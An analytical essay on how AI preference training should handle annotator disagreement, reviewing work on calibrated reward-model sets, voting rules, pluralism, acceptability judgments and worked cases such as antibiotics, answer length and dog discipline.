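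A few models can represent a large population. Suppose k people are chosen at random and each is given a reward model that matches their preferences exactly. If a share p of the population favours one response in a pair, the share of models favouring it estimates p with an average squared error of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 models, the typical error is no more than ten percentage points, regardless of the population's size. Halpern and colleagues prove a result of this form, but also that finding a perfectly calibrated set can be computationally intractable.

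The method builds the set of reward models one at a time. The first model learns from the share of annotators who preferred each response. The next learns from the remaining error, so it focuses on pairs where the set so far favors one side too strongly. After each addition, the method readjusts all the weights. The experiments used a set of eight Llama-3-8B reward models for each of four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Two to four models were enough to match the votes on new prompts better than any single reward model could, and the gains faded after about six.

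That comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because it limits a single reward model to all-or-nothing votes. On a 70 to 30 split, such a vote is off by at least 30 points, whereas a Bradley-Terry model with a margin of 0.85 would predict the split. The set adds a collection of consistent rankings, each of which can be used to train a separate chatbot.

The rankings in the set may not match the preferences of any real group. Suppose half of all people want blunt responses and half want short ones. The people who want blunt responses might be the same people who want short ones, or they might all prefer long ones. Vote shares on pairs that differ in only one of these qualities would be the same either way, so the set could include a ranking that favors blunt, short responses even if nobody wants both. Halpern and colleagues accept that the true mixture of preferences can't be recovered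 from such data and aim only to match the votes.

The set would also preserve mistakes. If everyone prefers a correct answer about antibiotics but 20% of the labels are flipped, a calibrated set gives a fifth of its weight to models that prefer the wrong answer. The team proves that a developer can remove outliers, models that disagree with the population far more than necessary, without losing much calibration. But this may also remove models that represent sincere minorities. If 80% of people always favour tact and 20% always favour bluntness, the blunt model disagrees with a random person four times as often as the tactful one does, so a limit of three times the minimum disagreement would exclude it.

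### When the system can give only one answer

Even a perfect model of disagreement doesn't determine which response to give. Halpern and colleagues describe several uses for their weighted set of models. A chatbot could present a range of views, combine them in one response, follow the model that best matches what the user has asked for, or pick a model at random according to the weights.

Picking responses at random, in proportion to how many people prefer each style, keeps minority preferences visible but pleases fewer people. If 70% of users want tact and 30% want bluntness, this gives users what they want 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Always being tactful does so 70% of the time, but the users who want bluntness never get it.

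Merging the preferences requires a rule, and reasonable rules can give different results. The table adds a mixed response, which offers some comfort before giving the prognosis, and assigns each response an invented value for each of the two groups.

| | Tactful | Mixed | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the 70% | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Value to the 30% | 1 | 4 | 14 |
| Borda count | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
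| Average value | 3.8 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| Value to the worse-off group | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The Borda count selects the tactful response, the highest average selects the blunt one, and protecting the worse-off group selects the mixed one. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how a developer could combine such aims, for example by maximising average welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group. Their method and the last two rows of the table both need values that are comparable between people, which preference labels don't supply. A large personal margin shows that someone chooses consistently, but not that they have more at stake than someone else.

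Personalisation avoids the compromise only if the system can identify what the current user wants. The annotators' records can't show what the man whose father has cancer wants, because he was not an annotator. The chatbot has to infer his preference from what he has written, or ask him how much he wants to know.

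## Should a real conflict of values be treated as noise?

Treating dissent as noise makes sense when the question being labelled has a correct answer that the dissenters missed. When people disagree because they hold different values, treating dissent as noise settles the conflict in favour of the larger group, even if nobody decided that the larger group should win. Researchers disagree about what developers should do instead and how often the conflict is real.

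### One system, one policy

A chatbot that answers millions of people needs some default behaviour, which the developer has to get from conflicting labels. Averaging gives every annotator the same weight and produces a single score that training can use. Developers rely on it, though few researchers defend it as a theory of fairness. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of work that applies voting theory to preference training, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) report that many prominent systems reduce the labels on each pair to a majority vote and discard the split as noise.

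The survey also gives a good argument for averaging. Pooled training ranks responses by their Borda count, so with several candidates it favours one that most people find tolerable over one that a narrow majority loves and everyone else hates. That seems a reasonable aim for a system that serves the public. Critics answer that favouring broadly tolerable responses also tends to produce bland ones, since distinctive responses tend to attract both strong support and strong opposition.

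Averaging is less stable than it looks, too. Suppose 60% of people prefer the tactful response to the man whose father has cancer, and 40% prefer the blunt one. The tactful response wins. Now add a clumsy paraphrase of the blunt response, which everybody ranks just below the original. The Borda counts become

tactful: (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.57

blunt: (0.4 + 0.5 + 1.0) / 3 = 0.63

The blunt response now ranks first, although nobody has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues consider near-duplicates a structural problem for language models, which constantly produce paraphrases of the same answer. Taking a majority vote on each pair first would prevent this particular reversal, because the tactful response still beats both of the others. However, it would also give a 51% majority the same weight as a unanimous one.

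A defender of averaging can reply that developers could merge the duplicates, and that a bland default does little harm if users can ask for something else. The second point is convincing for tone but less so for refusals, which users usually can't override.

### Keeping the disagreement

Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue that developers should preserve disagreement as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German). They call legitimate disagreement "human label variation" to distinguish it from errors such as misreading the instructions. Language researchers once discarded this variation as noise and later began to use it as a signal that improves models. Xu and Plank want developers to go further, because anyone who values disagreement only as a signal could discard it whenever that raised a benchmark score.

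The practical proposals are modest. Developers would recruit annotators the way survey researchers recruit respondents, publish each annotator's labels instead of an average, and collect ratings and written evaluations as well as comparisons.

One objection is that many situations call for a single decision. Xu and colleagues answer with the example of a court, which issues one binding ruling by majority but also records dissenting opinions for later judges to draw on. They also cite a language model that helped small groups with opposing political views write shared statements. But the court comparison depends on dissenters giving reasons, and preference labels contain none, so a developer would also have to collect explanations. Xu and colleagues accept that pluralism takes more resources.

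The paper's claim of intrinsic value is harder to defend than its proposals. Fair treatment of the people who disagree seems to be what matters, and a developer could publish every label without making the chatbot any fairer to the minority. The paper also relies too heavily on *Diverging Preferences*. It cites that study as showing that pure annotation error explains fewer than 25% of disagreements, but the study counted faults in the responses, not annotators' mistakes.

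### Choosing the rule in the open

Every method of training on conflicting labels uses some rule to combine them. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should therefore choose this rule deliberately and openly, using social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions.

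One of their examples shows how much the result depends on the rule. Twenty-three voters rank three options: four rank them A > B > C, four A > C > B, nine B > C > A, four C > A > B, and two C > B > A.

| Rule | How it works | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | An option earns a point for each rival a voter ranks below it | C |
| Instant runoff | Drop the option with the fewest first places, then recount | A |
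| Ranked pairs | Follow the head-to-head majorities, dropping the narrowest if they form a circle | B |

Three reasonable voting rules produce three different winners from the same ballots. More data would not settle which rule is right, because the rules are based on different ideas of fairness.

Conitzer and colleagues suggest two ways to make the rule explicit. A developer could have a jury rank the responses to each prompt, then combine the rankings by a stated rule before training a reward model on the result. Or the developer could train a model to predict how a particular person would rate a response, use it to simulate ratings from a representative sample of the people affected, and combine those ratings. The researchers expect such methods to be fairer, to catch mistakes that a narrow group would miss and to win wider acceptance, but they don't test these predictions in the paper.

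The main difficulty is that people who disagree about values will probably also disagree about voting rules. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions unless one person's ranking always prevails. But his theorem applies whether a developer states the rule openly or leaves it hidden. Many usable rules remain if the developer drops the condition that the collective ranking of A and B should depend only on how people rank those two. Choosing a rule openly also gives the people who lose under it something specific to object to.

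Sometimes no collective choice is necessary. Friends who can't agree on a restaurant can split into two groups, and Conitzer and colleagues consider a similar option for AI, building several systems instead of one. They also warn that separate systems could divide people unnecessarily, that a national government may need one system for all its citizens, and that systems built to serve opposing groups might come into conflict.

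### Is there a preference to count?

All of these proposals assume that a label expresses a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues want developers to check this assumption before they argue about how to aggregate labels, because the remedy depends on why annotators disagree. If two annotators value different things, personalisation may help. If they understood "helpful" differently, the developer should rewrite the question. If neither had a preference, personalisation won't help.

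Their tests check for inconsistency, which may not be a good reason to exclude someone's labels. A woman who hasn't decided how a chatbot should talk about death still has an interest in how it talks to her. Inconsistency is also common. The median PluriHarms annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on 37% of the similar prompts they rated. Some of those prompts really did differ, but a developer who excluded everyone with a rate that high would lose half the annotators.

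The team replies that answers vary in how much they reveal, so a developer can weigh them instead of simply accepting or rejecting them. They accept, for example, that somebody who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that may be worth learning. This is sensible, but their own filtering experiment removed whole annotators. Their tests also only postpone the question of aggregation, because any conflict that remains afterward still needs a rule for combining the answers.

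### When people would accept either answer

An annotator comparing two responses has to pick one, even if both are acceptable. Chua and colleagues argue in *Hidden Consensus* that forcing a choice can make people appear to agree on one best response, and that training towards a single winner discards other responses that most people would have accepted. Each prompt and its three responses went to three of their Malaysian participants, who could accept as many responses as they liked. They accepted more than one response in 225 of 321 cases, exactly one in 90 and none in six.

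| Response | Prompts where it was the single winner | Prompts where most people accepted it | Total acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57 | 79 | 212 |
| B | 36 | 80 | 220 |
| C | 14 | 73 | 193 |

Response C rarely won, yet most participants accepted it on 73 of the 107 prompts. On a question about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted a response that gave pragmatic advice. Two of them also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations, and a single-winner rule would have discarded that response.

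The contrast between the columns is partly an artefact, because two or more responses tied for the most acceptances on 44 prompts. If the team broke ties alphabetically, A would have gained wins at the expense of B and C, which would explain why A won far more prompts than B despite having fewer acceptances. The overlap is also close to chance, even on a stricter count. All three participants accepted the same two or more responses on 23 prompts, while random acceptance at the same overall rate would have produced about 20.

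The distinction between ranking and accepting is still useful. Suppose again that 60% of people prefer the tactful response. If 95% would accept it, a chatbot that is always tactful fails only 5% of people, but if only those 60% would accept it, the chatbot fails 40%. The comparison labels are the same in both cases, so a developer has to ask about acceptability separately. Chua and colleagues didn't ask participants to rank the responses, so it is unclear how often people rank a response differently but still accept it.

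### What changes when training keeps the disagreement

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested how the choice of annotators and the handling of disagreement affect a trained model. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to each rate five responses to prompts about gender. People rated each response on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. About three people rated each response, and their ratings differed about 85% of the time.

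Some of the differences were between groups. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. For emotional awareness, conservatives had 27% higher odds of giving a higher rating than liberals, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants. People within each group also disagreed a lot, with Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity between 0.33 and 0.44 in all six groups.

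The team then used DPO to train seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group's ratings at a time. GPT-4o-mini scored the results from 0 to 1. Models trained on women's ratings were 0.035 less toxic than those trained on men's. Emotional awareness was 0.049 higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher after training on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'. These effects are small but statistically significant.

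Ali and colleagues call the higher scores improvements, which assumes that GPT-4o-mini applies the right standard of emotional awareness. That standard may simply be closer to the one held by liberal and White participants. A model trained on Black participants' ratings might suit those participants better and still score lower.

In a further experiment, the team used everyone's toxicity ratings but handled disagreement in five ways.

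| Treatment of disagreement | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| Keep one rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than a majority vote, and the team concludes that disagreement is information. But averaging did nearly as well, even though it also leaves one rating per response and doesn't show who dissented. The benefit may therefore come from retaining how strongly people felt, which is consistent with a five-point scale reducing toxicity by 0.242 and a yes-or-no scale by only 0.198. Unanimous cases may have produced a poor result because there were too few of them, at only about 15% of responses.

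The experiment is therefore decent evidence that a majority vote discards useful information. But the team measured toxicity, which every version of the training aimed to reduce. They didn't measure how well the model served the people who were outvoted, so the experiment isn't evidence that keeping disagreement treats the minority better.

### Three test cases

#### A factual error

Suppose a user asks whether antibiotics cure a cold, and 20% of labels favour the response that says they do. A developer should treat those labels as noise, because the answer is false. Correcting for them restores the margin they took from the correct response, without denying anyone anything they were entitled to.

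The majority of annotators can be mistaken. Conitzer and colleagues point to research on voting as a way to settle questions of fact, but voting can make a group either more or less accurate than its members. If each of 101 annotators is independently right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if a popular misconception lowers each annotator's accuracy to 40%, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time, and a method that removes dissent would remove the correct labels.

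For a question like this one, the best evidence comes from outside the labels, in a medical reference or an expert's verdict. Asking annotators for their reasons also helps. In *VariErr NLI (2024)*, four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each label in a sentence. In a second round, they judged whether the labels and explanations were valid. An annotator who rejects their own earlier explanation has probably made a mistake, while one who stands by it may have read the sentences differently.

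An annotator might also explain that she noticed the error about antibiotics but preferred that response for its kindness. Her label then reflects a value, though perhaps not one the developer asked about. Anthropic instructed its annotators to check facts and not to reward falsehoods, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Under those instructions, her label is an error whatever her reason was.

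#### A taste for short answers

Suppose that 60% of labels favour short answers and 40% favour long ones, with the same information in both. If the developer treats the 40% as mistakes, the chatbot gives everybody short answers. The harm to each person is minor but unnecessary, because a chatbot can easily write at different lengths for different people.

No outside authority can say which length is correct, but a developer can find out whether the split comes from lasting tastes by asking each annotator to judge the same pair twice. Annotators in two firm camps would almost never contradict themselves. If every annotator instead chose the short answer 60% of the time, they would contradict themselves 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), as often as two different annotators disagree.

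If some annotators firmly prefer short answers and others firmly prefer long ones, personalisation or a length setting would serve both groups. If every annotator is undecided, there is little to personalise, and a short default would be fine. The same annotator may also want a short answer about necklaces and a long one about chemotherapy. In a dataset that recorded only length, this would look inconsistent, so the repeated pairs should cover several kinds of question.

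#### Physical discipline for a pet

When a developer treats a real conflict of values as noise, the assistant learns to follow whichever view is more common among the annotators almost every time. For example, a user asks how to smack a dog that keeps biting. One response explains how, and the other declines and suggests different ways to train the dog. If 70% of annotators prefer the second response and the developer treats the other 30% of labels as noise, the assistant will almost always decline. In a pool where 70% accept physical discipline, the same procedure would produce an assistant that almost always explains how to smack the dog.

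Some of the dissent may be error, and some may come from an unclear rule. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability (2026)* sorts disagreements about safety labels into operational failures, policy ambiguity and value pluralism, with examples from AI annotators. In one kind of operational failure, the annotators disagreed about a safe response to an unsafe request, although they were supposed to judge only the response. An annotator could make the same mistake in the dog example by judging the question instead of the response. The policy is ambiguous if it forbids help with causing harm but doesn't say whether animals count, or whether describing a practice amounts to recommending it.

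A developer can test for each of these. Repeating the instruction should fix the operational failures, and a more precise rule should remove the ambiguity. Part of the dispute is factual, such as whether smacking stops a dog from biting and how often it causes injury, so the developer could show everybody the same evidence. If annotators still disagree, and their verdicts don't change when the question says "correct" instead of "smack", the remaining dispute is a value conflict about how much a dog's pain matters and how far an assistant should defer to its user.

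Evidence from other borderline requests suggests that some disagreement would remain. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) selected prompts of intermediate harmfulness and found that more educated, male and liberal annotators tended to see less harm in them, while people who had experienced more abuse online tended to see more. The effects were small. Personal traits explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, and about 7% when the model included combinations of traits.

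GPT-4.1 predicted a person's ratings more accurately from that person's past ratings than from everyone's average ratings. Its average error on new prompts was 20 points out of 100 when it saw 100 of the person's own ratings, and 25 points when it saw the averages. Some of this gain could come from learning that a person tends to give high numbers, which is a habit rather than a value. Even so, random errors could not have made individuals more predictable.

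### Sincere views that would harm others

A developer doesn't have to act on a view just because it is sincere. A label shows what the annotator wants, but acting on it may harm someone who labelled nothing, such as the dog. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that animals and small children may need people to represent them, because developers cannot easily ask for their preferences.

Majority voting can't protect the few people a response endangers, since a large majority may be content with it. Prioritizing the worst-served group doesn't solve the problem either. Xu and colleagues propose measuring "minority regret", the loss that a minority suffers compared with a model trained to suit it. By that measure, people who want help hurting someone lose a great deal when the assistant refuses, so a developer has to decide which losses count before the measure is useful.

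Overruling such a view is different from correcting an error. If a developer records the overruled labels as mistakes, a method that estimates each annotator's reliability will give less weight to those annotators' other labels. Yet someone who approves of smacking dogs may be an excellent judge of whether an explanation of compound interest is clear. It would be better to exclude the disputed labels under a stated rule, without counting them against the annotator.

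### Annotators who don't resemble the people affected

The choice of labelers can decide a question before any rule applies. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians, who split 49% to 48% over whether to keep privileges for Malays and other indigenous groups or treat everyone equally. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents in East Malaysia supported equal treatment. A reward model trained on a representative sample would learn a margin close to zero on this question. A model trained only on young Malays would learn a margin of about 1.0, and the labels would not show that other groups were missing.

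Xu and colleagues recommend survey methods as a partial remedy. Developers would define the population first, recruit to quotas, and give more weight to groups that are still underrepresented. An analysis they cite found that the developers of major models almost stopped describing their annotators after 2022, so outsiders can rarely check whether those annotators are representative.

Reweighting assumes that the few annotators from a group resemble the rest of that group, and the weak influence of personal traits in PluriHarms makes this doubtful. It also doesn't change how training aggregates the labels, and Chua and colleagues note that a diverse pool can still produce a reward model with a single viewpoint if training averages the diversity away.

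### Rules that annotators can't change

Developers decide some of the assistant's behaviour in advance. Anthropic's 2022 instructions were that the assistant should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests, and it was not up to annotators to decide whether it should. When a label is supposed to record whether a response follows a rule, a label that goes against the rule is an error for training purposes, even if the annotator sincerely thinks the rule is wrong.

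Such rules can protect a minority as well as overrule one. *SpecEval (2025)* reproduces a rule whose example has a user asking whether to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder. The response marked as bad argues for adoption, while the one marked as good sets out the advantages of each option. If most annotators favoured adoption, their labels might well reward the bad response, but the rule would keep the case for buying from a breeder in the answer.

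A fixed rule moves the value conflict to the people who write it. Halpern and colleagues make this point about constitutional AI, where someone has to combine many people's principles into one document and decide what happens when those principles conflict. Annotators who dissent can help the developer judge whether the rule is a good one, provided the developer asks them both which response follows the rule and which they would prefer. With only one verdict, the developer can't tell an annotator who misread the rule from one who rejects it.
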